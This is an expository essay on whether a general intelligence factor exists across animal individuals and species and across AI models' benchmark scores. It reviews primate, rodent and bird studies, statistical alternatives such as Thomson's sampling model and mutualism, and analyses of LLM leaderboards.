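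The children and chimpanzees scored equally on physical tasks partly because the children were young. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), and ten-year-old children would have far outperformed them. So the battery shows that social skills come early in human development relative to physical ones, not that humans and chimpanzees end up with the same physical understanding.

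The battery has not produced a neat ranking of other species either. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the full battery to olive baboons and long-tailed macaques and found that they performed comparably to great apes, despite having much smaller brains. The 2020 raven study reached a similar conclusion about ravens, using its own version of the battery.

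Two other studies looked at individuals and species together. In 2012, Herrmann and Josep Call analysed how 23 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans performed on eight non-social tasks. They found no general factor, though a few animals did consistently well. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, reanalysed results from 99 animals of four great ape and three monkey species on 17 tasks. They had sorted the tasks in advance into inhibition, memory, tracking objects that change places, and recognising when one object supports another. They found a factor for these domains as well as one for species. Burkart and colleagues count this as evidence against *G*. The case against a single ranking is clear enough, but the species factor suggests there may have been some overall differences too.

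Burkart and colleagues offer two reasons why studies of this kind might miss a real *G*. The first is that individual scores are noisier than species averages. In one memory experiment, marmosets and squirrel monkeys as groups followed the forgetting curve that psychologists would expect, but several individuals did not fit it at all.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose differences between species account for a fifth of the variation in individual animals' scores on each of two tests, and the species' true abilities on the two tests correlate at 0.7. Suppose also that there is no *g*, so an animal that is unusually good for its species on one test is no more likely to be unusually good on the other. By Spearman's formula, individual animals' scores would correlate at only 0.14. Averaging the scores of 15 animals from each species would raise the correlation to about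 0.55.

The second reason is that the species may have been too alike. Great apes probably differ little in *G*, and their habits could easily hide any difference. Chimpanzees and orangutans, for example, are keener than gorillas and bonobos on extracting hidden food, which may help them on some tasks and not others. There were also very few species to compare. With four species, two sets of averages have to correlate above 0.95 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, and with seven, above 0.75. Neither study could have detected a moderate *G* from species averages alone.

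These are fair defences, but they make *G* harder to refute. If broad samples of species reveal a factor and narrow ones do not, *G* may describe the gap between apes and lemurs but not much of the difference among apes. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) notes that researchers have seldom retested the same animals, so neither side knows whether the reported differences between species would appear again.

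### What the combinations of *g* and *G* would mean

Since either factor can occur without the other, there are four possible results. The table gives Burkart and colleagues' reading of each.

| | Evidence for *G* | No evidence for *G* |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence for *g*** | General intelligence, particularly if other evidence supports both factors | Only a few of the species have *g*, or the species are so close in *G* that their specialisations hide it |
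| **No evidence for *g*** | Separate abilities that have accumulated in some species more than others, or studies too small to detect *g* | Separate abilities, each suited to its own kind of problem |

Some of the primate evidence falls in the bottom left of the table, with a fairly strong *G* and a weak or missing *g*. Abilities could accumulate in this way if lemurs had one specialised ability, monkeys had that one and a second, and apes had those two and a third. Apes would then do best overall without any general ability.

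Burkart and colleagues think this unlikely and attribute the missing *g* to small samples. They would expect separate abilities to evolve in response to each species' own problems, which should give each species a different mix of abilities rather than produce a consistent ranking of species. They also argue that a specialised skill needs little brain tissue, so a collection of them would not explain why *G* rises with brain size.

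But Deaner and colleagues allow that primates might have a few distinct abilities that tended to evolve together, each of which helps with several kinds of problem. This would produce the same rankings as one general ability. To tell the two apart, they suggested looking within species, since one general ability should make the same individuals good at everything. The average correlation within species, 0.185, is too weak to establish a general ability, but many animal tests are so unreliable that it can't rule one out either. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reject the whole line of argument because they regard general intelligence as a statistical abstraction that can't support any conclusions about how minds evolved.

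### Objections to ranking species

The number of published reports of a behavior depends on how much a species is studied. Thousands of hours of watching chimpanzees will turn up more tool use, and more of every other behavior, than a short visit to a little-known lemur. This difference in research effort alone would create a common factor. Reader and colleagues therefore used the number of papers on each species to estimate how many reports to expect, and analyzed only how far the actual count was above or below that estimate. They got similar results with several different measures of research effort.

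This correction would not remove the bias of observers who already think of apes as clever and so may be readier to describe an ape's behaviour as deception or innovation. Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis without the great apes and again got an equivalent result. They also note that if observers had underrated lemurs and their relatives, these animals would be expected to score lower than monkeys, but their scores were not significantly lower. Still, a few kinds of animal dominate some of the counts. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* (2013) reports that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys together supply 96% of recorded cases of primate tool use, and that they remain far above the average after a correction for research effort. The analysis without the great apes still included the capuchins.

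Another objection is that a single ranking hides what each species is good at. Birds that store food for the winter can be excellent at remembering where they put it without being any better at other problems. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, quoted in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (2013), observed that nobody would rank dolphins, moles, horses, bats and gibbons on one scale of competence at moving about. Ranking them by speed would be possible, but we would learn little from it about digging or flying. *More Than One Cognition*, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's summary of a review by Juliane Bräuer, Natalie Uomini and colleagues, makes the same point about chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows. Each is highly sophisticated in one area and poor in others that researchers generally assume go with it.

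Defenders of *G* mostly accept this. Deaner and colleagues say that an overall difference is compatible with any number of specialisations, and they reject the old idea of a ladder of species leading to humans. Reader and colleagues' family tree doesn't fit a ladder either, since high *G* seems to have evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. This leaves a narrower claim than "some species are more intelligent", namely that some primates do better than others on average over a particular set of tasks. A bird with a superb memory for its food stores could rank low on that set.

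Who chooses the tasks therefore matters a great deal. Bräuer, Uomini and colleagues object that psychologists take human abilities as the standard and look for them in other animals, which favours species that resemble people. They point to animals that outperform humans at navigation, pattern recognition, statistical reasoning and waiting for a reward. A battery of such tasks might also produce a common factor, with humans ranked below several other species.

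Ravens have succeeded at human-centred tasks, so these tasks don't favour only our close relatives, but they may still be an unfair sample of what animals can do. All the problems in Deaner and colleagues' analysis required vision, and the researchers acknowledged that they might have found a general ability only for visual problems. Checking this would have required results from lemurs and monkeys given the same learning problems with smells in place of objects, and there were none in 2006.

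## What a common factor does and does not show

Suppose a researcher tests hundreds of animals on varied and reliable tasks, smells included, and finds a strong common factor. To conclude that the animals have a general ability, she needs three premises:

- Scores on the different tests correlate positively.
- They correlate because they have a common cause.
- That common cause is a general ability.

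A researcher can be confident of the correlations she has measured, but they could have arisen without a common cause, or from one that has little to do with intelligence.

*A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* describes the usual assumption that factor analysis detects something real that researchers should also be able to identify independently, for example in the brain. Alternatively, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains, *g* could be a consequence of test performance rather than a cause of it, just as a student's grade average summarises her grades but doesn't cause them.

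### Many small abilities

Spearman based his case for a general factor on the pattern of correlations between tests, not just on their being positive. If a single factor lies behind all the tests, and test A correlates twice as strongly as test B with one other test, then A correlates twice as strongly as B with all the others. Spearman argued that abilities shared by only some of the tests could not produce this pattern, because tests that shared an ability would correlate strongly with each other and hardly at all with the rest.

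The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that this holds only if the groups of tests don't overlap. He demonstrated the point with dice. Each die stood for a small ability, and a boy's score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to that test. Two tests that share dice will correlate, and the strength of the correlation depends on how many they share:

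correlation = shared dice / √(dice in test 1 × dice in test 2)

Thomson scored ten imaginary tests by throwing 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards two to five, so there was nothing close to a general factor. Two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice, with five in common, so they correlated at 5/√420, or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor.

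Thomson also calculated the correlations for ten tests that did have a general factor, 19 dice that counted towards every test. On average, these correlations differed from those of the first set by only 0.016. He estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell the two sets apart. He concluded only that the mathematics left open whether general ability was real.

He later developed this into what psychologists call the sampling model, in which the mind contains a large number of small, independent abilities, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random selection of them. If there are *N* bonds, and two tests draw on fractions *p* and *q* of them, the tests will share about *pqN*. The dice formula then gives:

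correlation = *pqN* / √(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*)

If six tests each draw on 40% of the bonds, every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, and the first principal component accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.4)/6, or 50% of the variance. That is within the usual range for humans. But if there are 1,000 bonds, any two tests share about 160, and only about four bonds contribute to all six.

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that the model assumes the general ability it is supposed to replace, because if any bond can contribute to any test, the bonds are just general ability divided into parts. The objection has some merit. In the example, a person's total across all 1,000 bonds correlates at √0.4, or 0.63, with every test, so someone with a high total will tend to do well on a new test if it draws on the same bonds. For that kind of prediction, it hardly matters whether the bonds or a single cause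 produces the correlations.

The difference between many bonds and a single common cause does matter if something changes, because improving one bond helps only with the tests that use it, whereas strengthening a common cause should help with all of them. Tredoux's other main objection is that the model leaves out coordination, which complex problems require because their steps depend on one another. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who has defended Thomson's argument, agrees that the model is not a realistic picture of thought. In a passage quoted in *g a statistical myth*, he says he uses it only to show that the evidence usually offered for a single cause does not support one.

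Better statistical analysis of the same scores is unlikely to show which model is right. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares the two models, concludes that they are "statistically indistinguishable" although they imply very different things about the brain. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) also notes that correlations can't tell them apart.

The psychologists Kovacs and Conway take a position in between, proposing that tests from different domains overlap largely because they all use a few control processes, such as working memory. Burkart and colleagues argue that this would still be domain-general ability, which seems right if the shared processes are useful for almost everything. In that case, the sampling model is compatible with general ability, and the open question is how many shared processes there are and how widely animals use them.

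### Skills that help one another

In the mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out independent and then help one another develop. A child with a good memory learns words faster, for example, and knowing more words makes new information easier to remember. Scores become correlated as children grow up, although there was no single cause at the start.

A simplified calculation shows how little skills need to help each other to become correlated. Suppose each of two skills ends up at the level it would have reached alone, plus a fraction *c* of the other's final level. If the levels they would have reached alone are equally variable and unrelated, the final levels correlate at 2*c*/(1 + *c*²), which is 0.20 when *c* is 0.1. With six skills, each gaining a tenth of the final level of each of the others, the correlations rise to 0.39 and the first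 component accounts for 49% of the variance.

So the first component is about as large as in the sampling example, but for a different reason. Factor analysis can't be used to distinguish the two cases, because it doesn't test whether one ability affects another. Testing the same individuals at several ages would be more informative, because if mutualism is the main explanation, the correlations should be weak in the very young and grow stronger with age.

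Burkart and colleagues accept mutualism, in which skills strengthen one another as they develop, as a model of general intelligence. They suggest it might even help explain differences between species, since larger brains take longer to mature and so give this process more time. But an animal whose skills developed this way may have no advantage on a problem that uses none of them.

### Common causes that are not abilities

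Even if the scores do have a common cause, it could be hunger. If differences in hunger account for 30% of the variance on each of six food-rewarded tests, and nothing else connects the tests, every pair will correlate at 0.3. The first component will then account for 42% of the variance, which is large enough to be mistaken for *g*.

This problem has come up in studies of marmosets and tamarins. In some, females solved more problems than males, but females of these species are keener on food, while males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers accounted for whether the animals were paying attention to the task, the males did just as well.

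Researchers can measure such things separately, as Matzel's group did with mice, or choose tasks on which they matter less. Burkart and colleagues recommend reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two objects hides food, then has to switch when the experimenter moves the food to the other one. Poor eyesight or low motivation may slow the initial learning, but every animal has to reach the same standard before the switch. In marmosets, how long they took to reach that standard did not predict how well they handled the switch.

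### Mixing unequal groups

A common factor can also appear because a sample mixes two groups, one of which performs better overall. For example, half the animals might have grown up in bare cages and half in enriched enclosures, with the second group doing better on every test. Scores on different tests would then correlate across the whole sample, even if they were uncorrelated within each group.

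To work out the correlation in the whole sample, take the standard deviation within a group as the unit of measurement. Let one group's average be *d* above the overall average and the other's *d* below it, so the groups are 2*d* apart on every test. The variance within the groups is 1, and the difference between them adds *d*², for a total of 1 + *d*². Scores on two tests vary together only because of the difference between the groups, so their covariance (the average product of their distances from the overall averages) is *d*². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

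pooled correlation = *d*² / (1 + *d*²)

If the groups are two standard deviations apart, *d* is 1 and the pooled correlation is 0.5. If they are four apart, *d* is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. With six tests, the first component would account for 58% of the variance in the first case and 83% in the second, even though there is no common factor within either group.

A much smaller difference between groups, just under one standard deviation, would still produce a correlation of 0.185, the average that Poirier and colleagues found across animal studies. This doesn't mean that mixed groups explain their result.

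Differences in age can produce a common factor. Burkart and colleagues cite Herndon and colleagues' 1997 study of rhesus monkeys as evidence for *g*. In that study, the first component accounted for 48% of the variance across six tasks in 30 monkeys, which ranged from young adults under 15 to animals of 29 or older. The monkeys' scores on this component fell with age, so part of the 48% probably reflects the difference between young and old monkeys. Finding out how much would require comparing monkeys of the same age, or subtracting from each monkey's score on each task the average for its age.

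The pooled correlation can even be positive when the correlation within each group is negative. If two tests correlate at −0.3 within both groups, and the group means are two standard deviations apart on each test, the pooled correlation is (−0.3 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 0.35. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Species are groups too, so the same arithmetic explains how *G* can exist without *g*. Evidence that *G* reflects general intelligence doesn't show that *g* does, and Burkart and colleagues accept that researchers have to check each separately. A sample of AI models can also mix strong and weak groups, which could contribute to the general factor that *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports. That factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests.

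### Arden and Zietsch's objection

In a commentary on Burkart and colleagues' review, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch predict that researchers will find *g* in most animal species, whether or not those species have general intelligence. Random changes to a complicated system usually make it work worse, so a mutation that affects several mental abilities will tend to harm all of them. Individuals with more harmful mutations will therefore do worse on many tests.

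A neglected car, for example, is likely to have bad brakes, dim lights and a faulty heater. So the condition of these parts will be correlated across cars, even though no single part stops the car, lights the road and warms the passengers.

As support, Arden and Zietsch cite evidence that people tend to score lower on cognitive tests if more of their genome consists of long stretches in which both copies are identical. Such stretches expose the effects of harmful recessive genes. In another commentary, Ruben Arslan and colleagues add that intelligence correlates with health and height. They conclude that researchers should expect some correlation between abilities even if a species has only specialised ones. They would like researchers to give the same tests to less social species, and to measure health and size as well, to find out whether mental abilities correlate more strongly with one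 another than with everything else.

Arden and Zietsch think *G* has similar problems. Species differences in brain size or in the insulation around nerve fibres could make some species better at many separate abilities at once. Arden and Zietsch do not think harmful mutations could produce *G*, so *g* and *G* may have unrelated causes.

In their reply, Burkart and colleagues agree that a first component is not enough to establish general intelligence, but they propose a way to test the health explanation. If *g* only reflects health or an intact nervous system, all mental abilities should correlate, including inborn specialisations such as a bird's memory for where it stores food. If *g* reflects general intelligence, the correlations between inborn specialisations should be weaker.

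This test may be less decisive than it sounds. The main reason given for expecting weaker correlations is that nearly every member of a species should score at the top or bottom of the scale on such specialisations. But scores that barely vary can't correlate strongly with anything, so the correlations would be weak whichever explanation is right.

The reply relies on an analysis by Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues to connect *g* with *G*. They found that children outperformed chimpanzees by more on tasks more closely related to *g*. They then removed tasks one at a time, starting with those on which the children differed least. The relationship became almost perfect when only three tasks were left, but three points can easily fall close to a line by chance.

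Burkart and colleagues also argue that natural selection can act on *g* even if *g* emerges from many interacting processes. This claim about how *g* evolved may be true, but it would not make *g* a single ability.

### Checking the factor against other evidence

Human *g* predicts things outside the test battery, including school results, job performance, health and survival. Its correlation with working memory averages 0.72. Burkart and colleagues propose looking for similar evidence in animals and list how much of it existed in 2017. "Yes" in the table means that researchers had applied the check, not that the result was beyond dispute.

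| Check | Rodents, *g* | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Large samples, varied tasks, no sorting of tasks in advance | Mostly, but tasks not varied enough | Partly |
| Replication in new samples | Yes | *G*: yes; *g*: tried, without success |
| Measuring confounds such as motivation and anxiety | Yes | No |
| Avoiding tasks on which individuals may have specialised | Yes | No |
| Correlation with separate measures of control and memory | Yes | *G*: yes; *g*: no |
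| Training control or memory raises *g* | Yes | No |
| Correlation with brain size | Yes | *G*: yes; *g*: no |
| Evidence of natural selection | No | Yes |
| Correlation with transferring solutions across domains | No | No |
| Prediction of success on very hard tasks | Yes | No |
| Prediction of success in life | No | No |

Checking for specialisation helps researchers avoid missing a real *g*. Suppose all the chimpanzees in a sample can learn almost anything, but one has spent years using sticks as tools and another has spent years with people who point at things. Each will do best on its own speciality, so scores on different tasks may not correlate. Captive apes often have very different histories, so this could affect primate studies more than studies of laboratory mice, which grow up in nearly identical conditions.

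The rodent evidence is clearly better, particularly because training changed the scores. Arslan and colleagues argue that the case for a common cause is much weaker if training a supposed core ability does not improve *g*. They add that research on people has not established that such training works, so on this point the evidence from mice is arguably stronger than the evidence from humans.

Some of the other entries are weaker. The evidence on brain size in rodents, for example, comes from a 1993 study of rats, in which *g* correlated with brain weight in the second of two samples. The rats in that sample differed in brain size because some had been exposed before birth to a chemical that stunts brain growth. A chemical that damages much of the brain could impair many separate abilities, as Arden and Zietsch would expect.

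Arden and Zietsch also dispute part of the evidence that natural selection acted on *g*. Chimpanzees' scores are more heritable on tasks more closely related to *g*, which Burkart and colleagues take as a sign of strong recent selection. Arden and Zietsch reply that, other things being equal, strong selection should leave less heritable variation.

Success in life is hard to measure in animals, and the results so far are mixed. Among 21 male bowerbirds, a weak common factor correlated with mating success, but so did scores on four of the individual tasks. In another study of 11 bowerbirds, a stronger common factor did not correlate with mating success. The 2023 study of wild striped mice provided some of the missing evidence for rodents. Two abilities predicted survival, but they did not correlate with each other, so the result supports the value of particular abilities rather than of *g*.

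A negative result would not count strongly against general intelligence either. Burkart and colleagues point out that a larger brain takes energy that an animal could otherwise use for growth or reproduction, so the cleverest animals may not have the most offspring.

Primate researchers have made some progress on reliability. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) reports that individual apes' abilities are stable over time. Any *g* would require this stability, but stability isn't enough to show *g*, because an ape could have several stable abilities that are unrelated to one another.

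The check on transfer comes closest to what people usually mean by general ability. Burkart and colleagues suggest training animals to solve a problem in one domain, then testing whether they can apply the solution in another. If *g* reflects flexible intelligence, animals with higher *g* should be better at this. In 2017 there was no evidence of this in rodents or primates. The later studies of pheasants, babblers, dogs and striped mice mostly examined how scores on different tasks were related, not whether an animal could apply what it learned on one task to another.

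## The common factor in AI benchmark scores

Developers and leaderboards have published benchmark scores for thousands of AI models, far more subjects than any animal study has had. Several researchers have used these scores to repeat the analysis that Spearman ran on schoolboys. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and the pattern is stronger than in people and much stronger than in animals. Its cause is harder to identify, because developers build these models to do well on many of the same tests.

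### How large the factor is

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took the scores for *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* from a public leaderboard in March 2024. The leaderboard listed 3,862 models, but many were near-copies of one another, so they cut the sample to 591. All the correlations among the 12 tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac give as usual for people. The general factor in their factor model accounted for 65.6% of the variance. By the formula used earlier for mice, the first principal component would account for at least 75%.

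Part of the gap between models and people comes from how reliable the tests are. AI benchmark scores have a median reliability of 0.97, because some benchmarks have thousands of questions and models don't get tired. Ilić and Gignac estimate that the parts of a human intelligence test have a reliability of 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for unreliability with Spearman's formula would raise the average correlation between tests to about 0.6 for people and about 0.75 for AI, which would close almost half of the gap.

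The battery was also narrow. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The three on law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, so they were nearly equivalent to a single test. None of the 12 tested spatial ability or short-term memory.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on a more varied set of ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming and questions about long documents. Two were agent tests, in which a model has to complete a task over many steps. In Terminal-Bench it works at a computer's command line, and in τ-Bench it deals with a user in conversation. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across the ten benchmarks. It accounted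 for about 70% of the differences between models on Terminal-Bench and 67% on τ-Bench, so in this sample it explained scores on the agent tests nearly as well as scores on the other benchmarks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small difference makes it hard to argue that the categories measure separate abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that if scores on one mathematics benchmark predicted scores on another no better than they predicted scores on a history quiz, researchers would have little evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

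Kearns describes a 2023 analysis in which Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, rather than one, among 29 models and labelled them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51. As with the chimpanzee studies, correlated factors are compatible with a general factor above them.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

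Benchmarks go out of date quickly. Once the best models all score near 100%, developers stop reporting the results, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating a capability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark. They assume that the two determine the score:

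score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, *a*, sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose that an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1, and that the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at 1. A middling model scores 88% on it, which puts its capability at 2. The middling model scores only 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3, one unit above the model's capability. A new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 3. The old and new models were never tested on the same benchmark, but they can be compared because the middling model was tested on both. The new model's capability is two units higher than the old one's.

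Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now draws on 41 benchmarks and uses a more convenient scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

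The index assumes a single dimension, so it can't be used as evidence that there is one. It would assign every model a number even if the benchmarks had nothing in common, just as principal component analysis always produces a first component. The evidence comes from how well the single number reproduces the scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, predicted scores accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in actual scores. The errors had a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

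Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern with a principal component analysis. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its benchmark weights were positive. The second component was only borderline when compared with components from random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at interpreting images and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness".

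This would resemble a specialisation in one animal lineage, like the memory of food-storing birds. It also suggests that agent tests measure something besides the general factor, although the evidence is thin. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. If those models often came from the same developer, the estimates could have made the developers look more distinct than they are.

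Epoch now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own domain.

### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines whether the common factor has changed over time. It divides models into four periods and compares their scores on the same four benchmarks: MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems and a programming test. The last period begins with OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

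| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the rise and fall to how developers worked. In 2023 they all took the same approach, training larger models on more text, so their models differed mainly in how far they had scaled. Later, developers began to specialise.

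This may be right, but four models are far too few to show it. Four unrelated benchmarks given to four models would produce a first component of around 60% by chance, so the 64% is almost no evidence about how the benchmarks are related. Krakauer acknowledges that a second factor in this period can't be tested. The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is better supported, but it still depends on eight models in one period and seven in the next. In both of those periods, only the first component was larger than chance would produce.

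The factor could also have shrunk without any specialisation, because the later models were all good and so differed less from one another. Several scored close to the maximum on the older benchmarks, which left little variation to correlate. Haznitrama and colleagues' figure of 75%, from a much larger sample and harder benchmarks, suggests that a large common factor remained after reasoning models arrived.

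Krakauer also argues that the general factor was hiding specialisation. In a separate analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, removing the first component left seven of the ten correlations negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a sign that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. But the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores has to add up to roughly zero. Five numbers that always add up to zero can't all rise together. If they vary equally, their average correlation has to be −0.25, so the negative average is a product of the arithmetic.

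The exceptions were competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which still correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and programming, at 0.53. These correlations may reflect real, narrower abilities in addition to the general one.

### Individuals, species or relatives

The common factor among AI models resembles *G*, the factor across species, more than *g*, the factor across individuals within a species. Two copies of a model have learned exactly the same things, so they have no lasting differences for *g* to describe. Models differ because developers designed and trained them differently, much as species differ because they evolved differently.

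If so, a better comparison for the AI figures is the 65% that Reader and colleagues found across primate species, not the 40 to 50% found among people. The AI figures are not far above 65%, and the earlier reasons for caution about *G* then apply to AI as well.

Some models are more like breeds of dog than separate species. Developers often take someone else's model, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name. A leaderboard with thousands of entries mixes these variants with models trained from scratch.

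Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates in three increasingly strict ways, leaving 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, and got very similar results each time, so near-duplicates don't explain the factor. But the strictest method compared the models' names and sizes, and two developers can adapt the same original model and give their versions unrelated names. The 591 models could still descend from far fewer originals. A correction for shared ancestry, like the one Reader and colleagues made for primates, should be possible for AI models whose ancestry is public.

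Besides sharing ancestry, AI models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Their developers also know the benchmarks, as Krakauer notes, and work to improve their scores on them. Animals, by contrast, did not evolve to pass researchers' tests, such as the cylinder task. A company that works on every popular benchmark at once will produce models that do well on all of them, whether or not the underlying skills are related.

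Kearns doubts that models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the available models change so quickly that a factor found one year may not appear the next. A percentage from any of these studies therefore describes the models in its sample and may not hold for models in general.

### Release date and scale

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that combines old and new models has the mixed-groups problem again. Epoch AI warns that this problem affects its own correlations, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

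Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date in the sample of 19 models and five benchmarks by fitting a straight line through scores and release dates for each benchmark, then keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47 to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing it reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, which corresponds to a fall in the average correlation between benchmarks from about 0.88 to 0.71. Models that were good for their time on one benchmark therefore tended to be good for their time on the others. With only 19 models the exact figure is uncertain, but release date doesn't seem to explain most of the factor.

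The correlation between model size and the general factor is harder to interpret. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, and the general factor rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters. This resembles the link between brain size and *G* in animals. Animal researchers have taken that link as a sign that *G* reflects something real about the animals, but Kearns takes the correlation in AI as a sign that the general factor is only a stand-in for size.

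Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's number of parameters predicted. That is about the usual figure for people, and the first component would still explain around half the variance. But the number of parameters is only one part of scale. Models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they learned from, which could account for some of the remaining correlation.

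Kearns's main argument relies on a second analysis. An ordinary factor model of the 19 tasks produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. A new model that took size into account produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

But unlike the ordinary model, the new one both included size and used rescaled scores, which stretch the differences near the top and bottom of the range. Kearns also tried the rescaled scores without size, and the result was almost the same, with factors of 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling broke up the dominant factor. The three factors could correlate with one another, so there may be a general factor above them.

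Whether size is a confound depends on the claim someone wants to test. Suppose a company trains two models the same way, but one is ten times larger and does better on every benchmark. Size is then a common cause of the scores, and controlling for it would remove part of what needs explaining. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment of this kind, in which Google varied the size of its PaLM 2 model and found that scores on 27 benchmarks rose with size, though not evenly. Researchers can't test the effect of brain size this directly. But a larger model could simply be better at many separate things, as Arden and Zietsch suggested for larger brains.

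Testing whether some models are generally better than others of the same size requires controlling for size, and the remaining correlation of 0.48 suggests that some are. Release date is different because it can't cause anything by itself. It is a proxy for what developers had learned and spent by then, which may have improved one general ability or dozens of separate ones.

### Predicting other tasks

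In people, *g* matters largely because it predicts outcomes outside the test battery. The nearest AI equivalent would be a factor that predicts how models do on tasks that were not used to calculate it.

Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, calculated principal components from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models to learn how the components related to the missing task. Kearns then used the components to predict how the strongest 20% would do on that task. The average squared error was 1.47, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. Kearns's own model had an error of 1.16, but its improvement over the components was not statistically significant. If the common factor were only a stand-in for size, size should have predicted about as well. The test is fairly easy, though, because all 19 tasks are multiple-choice and come from one collection. The predictions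 also used five components, so their accuracy can't all be attributed to the first.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with a very different measure, the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variance in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Combining many benchmarks therefore seems to predict time horizons better than using a typical one. But capability scores and time horizons both rise with release date, which alone would produce much of this agreement. A stricter check would be whether a model with an unusually high capability score for its release date also has an unusually long time horizon.

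The third piece of evidence comes from Haznitrama and colleagues, who adapted three neuropsychological tests for AI models. Among ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But scores on one part of the battery, visual pattern puzzles, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. These puzzles are a classic measure of reasoning in people. With only ten models, the true correlation could be much higher, and a model may fail the puzzles because it misreads the picture. Still, a general ability should improve scores on different kinds of tasks, and visual puzzles differ from most of the benchmarks in the average.

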